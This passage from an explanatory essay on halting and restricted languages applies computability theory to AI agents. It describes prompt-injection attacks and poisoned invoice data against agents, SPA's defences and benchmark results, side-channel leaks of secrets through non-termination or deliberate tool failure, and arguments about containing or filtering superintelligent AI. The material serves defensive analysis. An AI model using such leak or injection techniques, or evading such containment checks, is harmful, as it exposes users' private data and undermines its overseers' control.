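| 2 | 2n + 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 | 29 |
| 4 | A tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, which has 19,729 digits |

LOOP can compute any single row of A. To compute A(m + 1, n), a program starts with 1 and applies row m to it n + 1 times, which takes one more level of nesting. But each LOOP program has a fixed nesting depth and number of instructions, and Meyer and Ritchie's bound limits how fast its output can grow. In A(x, x), the row number rises with x, so the function eventually exceeds the bound for every LOOP program.

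System T can compute all the rows with a single loop, because the loop can carry a function from one round to the next. It begins with the function that adds one. In each of m rounds, it replaces the current function f with a function that, given n, starts from 1 and applies f n + 1 times in succession. LOOP cannot do this because its registers hold only numbers.

### Self-interpreters in typed languages

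In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) built a self-interpreter for F-omega, a halting language with a rich type system. Researchers had long believed that the diagonal argument also ruled out self-interpreters in typed halting languages. Unlike `run`, their interpreter, `unquote`, turns a representation of a program back into that program, which can then run as usual. The representation must have no computation left to do, and different programs must have different representations.

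Verkleij, in *A study in meta*, explains a simple version that Brown and Palsberg give before their main one. It puts an unknown function g in front of the function in every call:

```
program:          double(3)
representation:   given g:  g(double)(3)
unquote:          given r:  r(identity)
```

Nothing in the representation can run while g is unknown. `unquote` supplies the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, and this leaves `double(3)`.

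The diagonal program would need the expression `unquote(x)(x)`, in which x is both the representation of a program and the input to that program. If x represents a function on whole numbers, the function expects a whole number, but x is a representation, which has a different type. The type checker rejects the expression, so nobody can write the program that leads to the contradiction.

Whether a restricted language can interpret itself depends on how an interpreter is defined. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) shows that practically any language whose programs all halt has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's definition if it can encode numbers and pairs. He calls his construction an abuse of the definition and asks for a better one. Verkleij describes a similar trick for interpreters that must produce a program's final form. The trick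 represents each program as a pair containing the program and its final form, so the interpreter only has to return the second half.

Ding and Zhang point out that real interpreters receive programs as text and check the types themselves. The representations of all programs then have the same type, so x can again play both roles. If the language can also join the text of a program to the text of its input, the contradiction returns and no self-interpreter exists. This case applies to the shop's server, which receives scripts as text.

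### Balanced brackets

Finite-state programs cannot perform even some simple tasks, such as checking that every opening bracket in a text has a matching closing bracket. Suppose a deterministic automaton with n states could do this. There are n + 1 texts consisting only of 0 to n opening brackets, so two of them, with i and j brackets, must lead to the same state. If i closing brackets are added to each, the automaton must accept both texts or reject both, but only the first is balanced.

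The shop meets this problem if it lets parcels contain smaller parcels. Limiting the depth solves it in principle. With at most 20 levels, 22 states are enough, one for each depth from 0 to 20 and one for texts that contain a mistake. But if the shop uses both boxes and bags, which must close in the right order, the automaton has to track the type of every open container. There are 2²¹ − 1 possible sequences, so it needs 2,097,152 states, including the one for mistakes. A program with a stack can handle any depth with only a few states.

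### Exponential gaps between automata

Changing the type of automaton can also increase its size exponentially. A nondeterministic automaton with k + 1 states can recognise texts of a's and b's in which the k-th symbol from the end is an a. It stays in its start state until it reads an a that it guesses is k-th from the end, then counts the remaining k − 1 symbols.

A deterministic automaton follows only one path, so its state has to record the last k symbols, which takes at least 2ᵏ states. Any two different texts of length k differ at some position i. After the same i − 1 further symbols are added to both, this position is the k-th from the end, so the automaton must accept one text and reject the other. Each of the 2ᵏ texts of length k must therefore lead to a different state. For k = 20, the nondeterministic automaton has 21 states and the smallest deterministic one has 1,048,576. If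 the host can read the text backwards, a deterministic automaton with 22 states is enough.

Regular expressions can be unwieldy even when the automaton is small. A deterministic automaton with four states can check that a text has an odd number of a's and an even number of b's. Veldhuizen, in *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, gives this regular expression for the same task:

```
((a|ba(aa)*b)(b(aa)*b)*(a|ba(aa)*b)|b(aa)*b)*
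    (a|ba(aa)*b)(b(aa)*b)*
```

### Blum's size theorem

When a program is rewritten from a Turing-complete language into one whose programs always halt, no computable function limits how much longer it may become. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, some program of length s in the Turing-complete language can be rewritten in the halting language, but only as a program longer than g(s). By comparison, replacing a nondeterministic automaton that has n states with a deterministic one never requires more than 2ⁿ states.

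For Python and LOOP, the proof uses a program that knows its own length:

```
def outlier(x):
    s = 5000
    programs = all LOOP programs of at most g(s) characters
    if x < number of programs:
        return run(programs[x], x) + 1
    else:
        return 0
```

The text includes code for g and for the LOOP evaluator `run`. The author pads the text with spaces to exactly 5,000 characters, or chooses a larger s if the text is already too long.

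1. The program halts on every input, because every LOOP program on the list halts.
2. For each x, its output on x differs from that of program x on the list. No LOOP program of at most g(5,000) characters therefore computes the same function.
3. Only finitely many inputs give an output other than 0. A LOOP program can store these outputs in a table, so the function is primitive recursive.

If g(s) is 10¹⁰⁰ times s, the shortest LOOP program for this function has more than 5 × 10¹⁰³ characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same argument works for finite-state languages. Veldhuizen concludes that some C programs that recognise regular languages become 10¹⁰⁰ times longer when rewritten as regular expressions.

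*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) explains the idea behind the theorem. Code in a halting language has to contain the proof that it halts, whereas in a general language the programmer can keep the proof elsewhere or never write it down. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) gives an example from logic. The proof of Chaitin's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about complexity, uses a short program that searches all provable formulas until it finds one of a certain form. The surrounding argument guarantees that the search ends, so the program needs no code to limit it.

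Blum's theorem guarantees only that some bad cases exist, and `outlier` has little practical use. Greg Brown's program for System T is a more realistic example, although he compared only one program. A condensed version takes up 336 kibibytes, while the program that generates it, written in the language Idris, takes up 75. Much of the difficulty comes from System T's lack of lists and other structured data, which Brown had to encode as numbers and functions.

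### Rewriting programs with explicit bounds

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In Python it takes a few lines:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    while b > 0:
        a, b = b, a mod b
    return a
```

LOOP has no `while`, so the programmer has to find a number of rounds that is always enough. The remainder `a mod b` is smaller than b, so b falls by at least 1 in each round and b rounds are enough:

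```
def gcd(a, b):
    repeat b times:
        if b > 0:
            a, b = b, a mod b
    return a
```

For 1,000,000 and 999,999, the Python version finishes after two rounds, while the new version runs 999,999. Because b at least halves every two rounds, a better bound is twice the number of binary digits in b, which is 40 rounds here. BlooP avoids the wasted rounds because its loops can stop early, but the programmer still has to find a bound.

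Turner's total functional programming has a similar problem. A function may call itself only on a part of its argument, but `a mod b` is a newly computed number, and the compiler has no proof that it is smaller than b. *Old Neglected Theorems* notes that a library can provide more general kinds of recursion, but argues that in System T they all depend on a hidden counter that decreases by one at a time, which makes programs slow. A richer halting language can reduce this slowdown, for example by letting functions call themselves on half of a number.

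Parsers often repeat work on a text left over from an earlier call. This one reads as many complete parcels as it can from the start of a text, and returns the rest:

```
def parcels(text):
    if text does not begin with "(": return text
    rest = parcels(text without its first character)
    if rest does not begin with ")": return error
    return parcels(rest without its first character)
```

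The first inner call receives part of the original text, so the compiler accepts it. The second receives part of `rest`, which is the result of another call. The result is always shorter than the original text, but the compiler has no proof of this. The usual solution is to add a counter:

```
def parcels(text, n):
    if n == 0: return error
    if text does not begin with "(": return text
    rest = parcels(text without its first character, n - 1)
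    if rest does not begin with ")": return error
    return parcels(rest without its first character, n - 1)
```

If n starts at one more than the length of the text, it never reaches 0, but the programmer must still write the first line, and the program's callers must handle an error that never happens. If the programmer instead starts n at 20 because the test parcels were all small, the program still always halts but rejects some valid texts, so guaranteeing that a program halts can replace an endless loop with a wrong answer.

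For some procedures, nobody knows a bound on the number of steps. The Collatz procedure halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, and nobody has proved that it reaches 1 from every positive integer. A LOOP program can follow the procedure only for a number of steps set in advance, and it must return a value even if it has not reached 1 by then.

Veldhuizen proves a general version of this difficulty. If a restricted language guarantees a behavioural property, such as halting, then rewriting a program from a general-purpose language in it, by steps that provably preserve the program's behaviour, is at least as hard as proving that the original has the property. If the property is undecidable, no algorithm can do this rewriting for every program that has it. Veldhuizen suggests that programmers may still prefer rewriting to writing formal proofs, because they see rewriting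 as an interesting puzzle. This may not be true of developers who have to restructure safe eBPF programs to satisfy the verifier.

A language can also require a proof of termination but store it separately from the program, so that the proof doesn't slow the program down. *Old Neglected Theorems* describes how the NuPRL system does this. The programmer then avoids the timer but still has to find the proof.

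### Servers that run indefinitely

A server should never stop, which seems to rule out halting languages. Turner's solution is to treat the server as a function from an endless stream of requests to an endless stream of answers:

```
server(request followed by rest) = answer(request) followed by server(rest)
```

The stream has no end, so the rule that each call must pass on a smaller part of its argument cannot apply. Instead, the function must produce a piece of output before it calls itself again. Because `answer` always halts, each answer arrives finitely many steps after its request. *Old Neglected Theorems* describes such a program as computing "for as long as one wishes, without bound".

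The rule excludes a server that silently skips spam:

```
server(request followed by rest) = server(rest)    if request is spam
```

If every request were spam, this server would run forever without producing an answer. The programmer can fix this by returning "ignored" for each spam request.

The shop's own server can wait for complaints in an ordinary infinite loop and run a script that always halts for each one, so the scripts do not need endless streams. The only program that runs indefinitely is one the shop wrote itself.

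### Everyday computation

Supporters of halting languages can correctly reply that nearly all everyday computation is primitive recursive. The class also includes some very slow computations. *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) mentions finding the prime factors of a number and solving 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A function belongs to the class whenever some program computes it within a number of steps that LOOP can compute. A LOOP program can compute this number and then simulate the original program for that many rounds, using the same construction as `slow_leak`. Since LOOP can compute towers of twos, any function outside the class takes longer than anybody could wait, at least on some inputs.

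The construction also makes Blum's theorem matter less in practice. The LOOP program has to contain the simulator, a formula for the time limit and the original program in a simpler form. If the formula is short, such as n², the LOOP version is longer by only a modest factor. The program `outlier` is an exception because no short LOOP program can compute a sufficient time limit for it. In practice, the main drawback of halting languages is therefore the work of finding bounds and restructuring code, whether a programmer does it or an AI model that has seen little code in the language.

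However, the reply gives little reason to use LOOP for untrusted scripts, because a language that expressive can also express `slow_leak`. The languages in which the shop can always check its rules cannot express some ordinary tasks. For example, a script limited to Presburger arithmetic cannot multiply a price by a quantity if both vary.

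## Restricted languages for code written by AI models

Most AI agents in 2026 write code in general-purpose languages, and the operating system or a virtual machine limits what that code can access. A few projects instead have the model write programs in a small language, which a checker can analyse before they run.

### Common practice

OpenAI explains in its account of the Codex sandbox that users can adjust the coding agent's limits to suit the task. For example, a user who wants Codex to sort photos might let commands change files in the picture folder but block network access so that no command can upload the photos. A few places inside the project folder, such as the folder with Codex's settings, are still read-only by default.

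The defaults are compromises. Commands can read widely because compilers and other tools need files from outside the project, but this exposes any configuration files that contain access keys. Blocking the network stops a command from uploading those keys, but also from downloading software it needs. If an agent plants malicious code in a formatting tool, as in the first section, the user might not see the change in the list of modified files, because version control often ignores the folder that holds such tools. The company relies on the model's training as a second layer of protection against such misuse.

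Other products move the code further from the user's data. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents three prototypes that run every command of an agent such as Claude Code or Codex in a separate Linux system, which can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps passwords and keys outside the environment that runs model-written code.

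The software company LangChain contrasts such sandboxes with a code interpreter. The designer of a sandbox removes capabilities from a complete computer, while the designer of an interpreter starts with only the language, including its loops and functions, and adds each tool. The interpreter approach makes it harder to overlook a way out, but it doesn't help the host check programs. If the shop adds `read_record` and `send_mail`, the interpreter will run `slow_leak`.

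### SPA's planning language

An agent normally chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one. An attacker can therefore influence its actions by hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that it reads, an attack known as *prompt injection*. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system in which a language model, the planner, writes the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never a tool's output. An interpreter then carries out the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps.

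A plan is a list of steps, and there are six kinds:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | Loads a result saved during an earlier request |
| `tool` | Calls a tool, which is the only way to affect the outside world |
| `q-llm` | Passes data to a second, *quarantined* model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format |
| `display` | Shows something to the user |
| `condition` | Makes one comparison and runs one of two lists of steps |
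| `loop` | Runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

The quarantined model handles free text, for example by finding the order number in an e-mail. The arguments of a step can be fixed values, variables, parts of variables, or lists and records made from these. The language has no arithmetic and no user-defined functions, so it cannot express `min(order.price, 100)`. A plan can still apply the refund cap with a comparison:

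```
tool       send_mail(address, "We have received your complaint.")
tool       record = read_record(customer)
loop       for each order in record.orders:
  condition    if order.lost = true:
    condition      if order.price ≤ 100:
      tool             issue_refund(order, order.price)
                   otherwise:
      tool             issue_refund(order, 100)
```

The real plans are in JSON, a common data format. Each tool step also includes a description of its purpose and of what its result means, which helps the planner reuse the result later.

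Every plan halts if every call to a tool or model returns. The proof is the same induction as for LOOP programs, because a loop's collection is finite and complete when the loop begins. The language also rules out the repeated doubling that makes some LOOP programs slow, because variables created inside a loop disappear at the end of each round, so no value can grow from round to round. If a plan has k steps, its loops are nested d deep, and no list has more than n items, the interpreter carries out at most k × nᵈ steps, so the shop could read a polynomial bound from the text of the plan.

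For the same reason, a plan cannot track how much a customer has already received unless a tool stores the total. The plan could pass all the orders to the quarantined model to get the right amounts, but then a language model would do the arithmetic, and any text in the record could influence the result.

### Confidentiality and integrity labels

Before a plan runs, SPA checks where its data can go. Every value has a label with two parts. The confidentiality part, C, ranks the value by how sensitive it is, and the integrity part, I, by how trustworthy its source is. The host can define many levels, but two of each are enough for the shop: public or private, and untrusted or trusted. SPA uses two rules:

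```
label of a combined value:  the most private C and the least trusted I
                            of everything it depends on

a flow is allowed if:       C(source) ≤ C(destination)
                            and I(destination) ≤ I(source)
```

Private data may therefore flow only to places cleared for private data, and untrusted data may not influence anything that requires trusted data. The shop's policy for each tool sets the most private and the least trusted input that the tool may receive, as well as a minimum label for its result. For example, `read_record` returns private data even if its input is only a customer number.

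The checker goes through the plan once, in order. It keeps a label for each variable and another for the current position in the plan. Inside a `condition` or `loop`, the position takes on the label of the data that controls it, because whether a step runs can reveal something about that data. For the refund plan, the checker finds:

| Step | Label of everything it depends on | What the tool may receive | Verdict |
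|---|---|---|---|
| `send_mail` | Public, trusted | Public and trusted only | Allowed |
| `read_record` | Public, trusted | Public and trusted only | Allowed, and the result is private |
| `issue_refund` | Private, trusted | Public or private, but trusted only | Allowed |

The checker would reject the plan if it e-mailed the customer's notes, because `send_mail` may receive only public data. It would also reject a plan that sends the fixed text "We have sent your refund" after each refund, because whether the plan sends this public text depends on the private record. It would allow the plan to send the same text once, after the loop has ended. The finite-state mail rule would block this harmless e-mail because it comes after a private read, so the labels are more precise here.

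The check is still conservative because it treats either branch of a condition as possible. It therefore rejects a plan that would leak data only in a branch that never runs. It also doesn't check amounts, so a plan that refunds `order.price` without any comparison would get the same labels and pass. The shop would have to enforce the cap elsewhere, for example with a Cedar policy.

The quarantined model cannot give its output a better label than its input had. For example, its summary of an untrusted e-mail is also untrusted, so an attacker cannot use the model to turn false information into trusted data. If a plan would display something that the user is not allowed to see, SPA hides that item and carries out the rest of the plan.

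Girrens and Wang give an example that shows why plans need integrity labels as well as protection from hidden instructions. On Monday, a user asks the agent to fetch a supplier's invoice and keep the details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. Even a correct plan may send the money to the attacker. SPA saves the invoice with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. When the new plan passes the account number to the payment tool, which requires trusted data, the checker detects that the number is untrusted and rejects the plan. However, SPA would also block payment of a genuine invoice from the same source, because it would have the same label.

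CaMeL, an earlier system from 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model. As Girrens and Wang describe it, CaMeL's planner translates the request into executable code, and each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy about these records. These policies can express rules that SPA's labels cannot, but the guarantee then depends on every policy being correct.

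### How SPA performed

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, chat, travel and banking. In 949 further runs, an attacker who knew the right sequence of tool calls for the target task hid instructions in the tools' results.

They also tested a version that protects the planner from malicious tool descriptions. In this version, a model sees only the user's request and invents the tools it would need. SPA later tries to match them with the installed tools.

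| Version | Tasks solved without an attack | Tasks solved under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tools, no label check | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Installed tools, label check | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Invented tools, no label check | 14.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Invented tools, label check | 6.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

With the installed tools, the label check stopped the last four successful attacks, all on a single banking task. It also cut the share of tasks solved almost in half. The checker refused about 53% of the plans, usually because a plan passed untrusted data from one tool to another that required trusted data. The versions with invented tools solved few tasks because SPA failed to match the tools in about three quarters of runs.

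These results suggest that fixing the plan in advance stops most attacks of this kind even without labels. But all four versions do this, so the comparison does not show how often the attacks would succeed against an ordinary agent with the same model. An agent that refuses or fails most tasks also gives an attacker fewer opportunities. The hidden instructions mostly test whether an attacker can change the plan, while the labels are also meant to stop false data in a correct plan, as in the invoice example.

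The researchers then split each task into two to five successive requests, so that later plans had to use saved results. The label check reduced the share of tasks solved from 62.5% to 35.3%, and the share of successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%. Plans retrieved the results they needed, when those results existed, 95.4% of the time without the check and 89.9% with it. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of false data that stays in storage until a later request.

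They suggest several ways to refuse fewer harmless plans, such as labeling each field separately or raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. For the invoice, a tool could compare the account number with the one on file for that supplier and mark it as trusted if they match.

### STELP

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write Python, but the host decides which parts of Python to accept. The host can list the permitted functions, packages and kinds of statement, and limit how deeply loops are nested. STELP parses each program, checks it against these settings, and then runs it statement by statement under further controls, such as a time limit on each tool call.

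STELP's settings can permit `while` loops, so the language doesn't guarantee that programs halt. STELP detects some obvious endless loops from the program's text and stops others when an overall time limit runs out. It also makes some other checks while the program runs. In one of the paper's examples, a program calls a search tool, adds an entry to a database, and then tries to open a network connection, which is forbidden. STELP stops the program at that line, but the database may already have changed.

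To test STELP, the researchers took 164 harmless programs and had the model Llama 3.3 70B insert flaws such as endless loops or commands that execute text from the internet. After people checked the results, 470 unsafe programs remained. STELP blocked all of them and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that searches programs for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. STELP added an average of 4.93 milliseconds to a program's running time, but less than 0.2 milliseconds in half of cases.

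The perfect blocking rate is weak evidence about other uses, because the researchers permitted only what the harmless programs in the same test needed. Most of the unsafe programs failed because they called a function or package that was not permitted. A host with more varied programs would have to permit more, and would presumably block less. The settings Shinde and colleagues list also do not track data between calls. If the shop permits `read_record`, `send_mail` and loops, STELP cannot refuse `slow_leak` without refusing many harmless scripts.

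### SafeScript

The developer of safescript, another language for agents, claims that hosts don't need a sandbox to run it. According to the documentation, the language has no recursion or ordinary loops. A program can repeat an operation only by applying a function to every item in a list (`map`), selecting some of the items (`filter`), or combining them one after another into a single result (`reduce`). The parser rejects functions that call themselves, directly or through other functions.

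The name of every secret a program reads and every network host it contacts must also be fixed text in the code, not a variable. A tool can therefore produce a *signature* before the program runs, which lists these names and shows which data may flow where. Suppose a program sends an access key to the service that the key is for, and an update also sends it to a stranger's server. The signature changes, and any program that imports the update fails to build unless the change is approved.

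These restrictions guarantee that every program halts, if its calls return. The developer also claims that hosts do not need time limits, but this doesn't follow, because calls can multiply, as they can in Ethereum contracts without loops. In a chain of 21 functions, where each of the first twenty uses `map` to apply the next one to ten numbers, the last runs 10²⁰ times, which takes more than 3,000 years at a billion runs a second. The signature includes an estimate of the running time, which adds up the times of all operations. But the estimate is an upper limit only if it also counts how many items each `map` processes, and that number may not be known before the run, because a program may receive its lists from a server while running. The developer's *Running foreign code in production without a sandbox* (2026) describes running such programs inside the server's own process, where a slow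 program could affect everything else the server does.

The documentation also calls the analysis "exact, not heuristic", but it cannot be exact about what programs actually do. If numbers can have any size, `reduce` can carry a set of registers from one item to the next, so a program can simulate M for as many steps as a list has items and send a secret only if M halts. The tool combines the data flows from both branches of every `if`, so it reports some that never happen. Ignoring the conditions themselves would be a more serious error, because a program could then test whether a secret starts with the letter "a" and send a fixed "yes" or "no" to a stranger. SPA prevents this by giving each step in a branch the label of the condition, but the safescript documentation doesn't mention such a rule or give any test results.

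### Guarantees for more expressive languages

A host can have the compiler enforce stronger rules instead of removing loops. VirtusLab describes Safe Scala, which restricts the general-purpose language Scala, its standard library and other software interfaces to a safe subset. The company says any program that compiles is guaranteed to run safely, but it still recommends combining this approach with a sandbox.

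In a system called LACUNA, a program contains holes for a language model to fill, and the code for each hole must pass a type checker. Types can express some of the shop's rules. Suppose the code for a hole must return a `Refund`, and the only way to create one is to call a function that the shop wrote, which applies the cap of 100. All code that passes the type checker then obeys the cap, whatever loops it contains. This is a form of access limit, because the code never gets direct access to the payment tool. However, the type alone does not guarantee that the code finishes.

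The LLMbda calculus is a small formal language for programs that call language models. It keeps the full power of a general-purpose language but adds labels that track information as the program runs. Its main theorem is a form of *noninterference*. For confidentiality, this means that two runs whose inputs differ only in private data produce the same public results. The theorem is *termination-insensitive*, so it covers only pairs of runs that both finish.

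For example, this program reads a record that may contain the secret note about suspected fraud:

```
record = read_record(request.customer)
if record.fraud_suspected:
    loop forever
return "done"
```

Whenever this program finishes, its result is "done", so it satisfies the theorem. But a customer who never receives an answer can guess what the record contains. A program that can also publish messages during the run can reveal much more:

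```
for n = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    publish n
    if n == secret: loop forever
```

Each message is the next number, so none of them depends on the secret, but the last number to appear is the secret. Revealing a 16-bit secret this way takes at most 65,536 messages, while a 64-bit secret could take centuries.

A halting language excludes these programs, but similar leaks remain. A program can still run longer for some values of the secret, and a step limit may then stop it only for those values. An error can have the same effect as an endless loop. SPA ends a request as soon as a tool fails, so a later e-mail with a fixed text goes out only if every earlier step succeeded. A malicious tool with permission to read private data could deliberately fail only when the data has a certain value, and anyone waiting for the e-mail would learn something about the data. SPA's label check does not detect this,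 because it gives the e-mail the same label whether or not an earlier step can fail.

### How well models write unfamiliar languages

AI models have seen a great deal of Python in training and little or no code in a new language. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, tested how much this matters. Anka is a language for processing tables of data. It allows only one way to write each operation, and a program must name every intermediate result:

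```
STEP find_expensive:
    FILTER orders WHERE price > 100 INTO expensive_orders
```

Anka includes `WHILE` loops and can send data over the internet, so nothing guarantees that its programs halt or keep data private. Its restrictions are meant only to reduce mistakes. Al Mazrouei gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a guide to Anka of about 100 lines and asked it to solve the same tasks in Anka and in Python. The model wrote ten programs per task in each language, and a task counted as solved if at least half of them gave the right output.

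Claude 3.5 Haiku had not been trained on Anka, but 99.9% of its Anka programs were free of syntax errors. It solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python. When tasks required three to five operations in a row, it solved 100% in Anka and 60% in Python, where it often reused a variable name and overwrote data it still needed. GPT-4o-mini solved 86.7% of these longer tasks in Anka and 60% in Python.

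The evidence for Anka is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Anka's whole lead comes from only ten such multi-step tasks. Python scored slightly higher on the other tasks with published results, at 95.7% against 95.2%. It also did better on the tasks with complicated conditions, though only by one task in ten. The overall figures leave out 20 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, the ones meant to provoke common mistakes. The instructions for Python also did not include a comparable guide, and telling the model to give each intermediate result its own name might have improved its Python programs too.

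SPA's results are less encouraging. Its planner, gpt-5.4-nano, received a full description of the language and three worked examples. In the version with installed tools and no label check, about 81% of runs got as far as starting the plan. The only check left before that point is whether the plan is well-formed, so the model apparently wrote an invalid plan in nearly one run in five. Girrens and Wang did not have the model write the same plans in Python, so the cause may be the unfamiliar language, the difficulty of the tasks, or the model's small size.

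*Constrained decoding* can prevent some of these errors. As the model writes, the software excludes any next symbol that would break the language's grammar. Girrens and Wang chose JSON partly because it works well with this method. But SPA also requires each variable to have a value before the plan uses it, which a grammar for JSON plans cannot ensure. A well-formed plan may also still do the wrong thing.

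Retries can help with both kinds of mistake. When STELP blocks a program, a second model writes an explanation of the problem, and the first model generates a new version. With Llama 3.3 70B, this repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, while 8% needed more than ten.

SPA does not allow retries. Girrens and Wang argue that a planner could otherwise keep changing an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. This is a real danger if the checker misses some violations, because each retry is another chance to find one. If the checker is sound, any plan it accepts obeys the rule, no matter how many attempts came before. Letting the planner correct a malformed plan also seems to carry little risk, because the plan's form is checked before any tool runs, so the check cannot reveal a tool's output. Such corrections might recover many of the tasks that SPA fails because of invalid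 plans.

The developer of safescript claims that language models can automatically translate most scripts into it, "even if their author never heard of it", but reports no experiment. All the models in the tests above were small or dated from 2024, and larger models from 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But none of the tests included the hardest parts of programming in a halting language, such as finding a bound for the loop in Euclid's algorithm or restructuring a parser so that a compiler can verify that it halts.

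## Whether restricting the code contains the AI that writes it

A checker can show that one script obeys the shop's rules, but the AI model that wrote the script keeps working after the script finishes. Several researchers have applied the theory of computation to whole AI systems. Some conclude that nobody can contain a sufficiently capable AI, while others conclude that an AI designed always to halt could be verified.

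### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, discuss superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the most gifted humans. They model it as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing R means stopping it whenever it would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. Their argument has three steps:

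1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. The proof uses an arbitrary program followed by a harmful operation, like the script `suspect` in the first section.
2. A superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, and its language includes at least one harmful operation.
3. Predicting whether a superintelligence will do harm is therefore as hard as predicting it for arbitrary programs, so no algorithm can contain one.

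They also claim that restricting programs and their inputs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence", although engineers verify restricted programs for tasks such as train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language and would take in the whole state of the world, because it could not otherwise help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

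In its response, CSER argues that a superintelligence need not run arbitrary programs. It says engineers could build an AI that surpasses humans at every task people routinely face without running such programs, because those tasks are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons. CSER accepts that such an AI might still be hard to predict in practice, because complex programs can have unintended consequences.

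*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) still uses the disputed premise when it argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a system may be able to run unpredictable programs without ever running one.

Many AI systems in 2026 can run arbitrary programs, since a coding agent can write and run any Python program. CSER describes a choice that hosts could make, but most have chosen differently. Even for these systems, the argument has a gap, because it works only if the harmful act depends on the result of the arbitrary program. Suppose the shop lets a model run any Python program on a computer with no connection to the refund tool. It is easy to tell that none of those programs will ever issue a refund of 101.

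The definition of containment is also very strict, because it requires the host to allow every harmless action. The theorem does not rule out a sound checker, which may refuse some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, but say that even the best would sometimes misjudge whether a machine is harmful. A sound checker's only mistakes would be refusing harmless actions, though the host might have to refuse most of what the AI could usefully do.

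Their practical evidence comes from tiny Turing machines. When they wrote, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it, and they argued that predicting a superintelligence must be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines halt and confirmed that none of those runs longer than the one Marxen and Buntrock had found in 1989. This supports CSER's point that people can settle particular programs even though no general algorithm works for all of them, but the proof came 35 years after Marxen and Buntrock's discovery, for programs with only five states.

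### AI that always halts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI. They propose building AI systems from verified parts so that the systems always halt. A *judge function* takes an input and the AI's output and returns whether the output is acceptable. The AI counts as aligned if the judge function accepts its output for every input. They claim that guaranteeing halting "also ensures the decidability of other non-trivial properties", especially alignment.

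For inputs of unlimited length, this claim is false. Suppose an AI, like `slow_leak`, simulates a program M for as many steps as the input has characters, and gives an answer the judge rejects only if M halts within those steps. This AI always halts, but it is aligned if and only if M never halts, and whether M ever halts is undecidable. Hoyrup's theorem describes the behavioural properties that become decidable, and "every output is acceptable" is generally not among them.

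Halting does make the question decidable for a single input, because the host can run the AI and show the output to the judge. Melo and colleagues use this to build a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed answer that the judge accepts. Everything the filter releases therefore meets the judge's standard, and nobody has to verify the AI itself. The filter works like a runtime monitor. It needs the AI to halt only so that there is an output to judge, so a step limit would work as well. Melo and colleagues compare the filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful outputs from language models but offer no such guarantee, because they learn what to block from examples.

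The claim about alignment becomes true if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and therefore always halts. If its inputs have L bits, a host can test all 2ᴸ of them. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 131,072 has 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

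Melo and colleagues call exhaustive testing intractable and suggest dividing the inputs into regions. Many networks behave like a simple linear formula within each region, so a checker could test a whole region at once, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also suggest limits on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps would take about 38 million years.

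They also propose giving the AI a reason to stop. Its score would be U = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time and eventually exceeds every possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the AI pursues the score it was given, and whether an AI does that is the problem their paper is meant to address. A counter that switches the AI off doesn't depend on the AI pursuing its score.

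Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make an AI aligned, and that the same kind of filter could make an AI provably misaligned.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues' proposal fails even for finite systems. His argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about sentences built from relations, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", such as "every refunded order was lost". No algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite databases.

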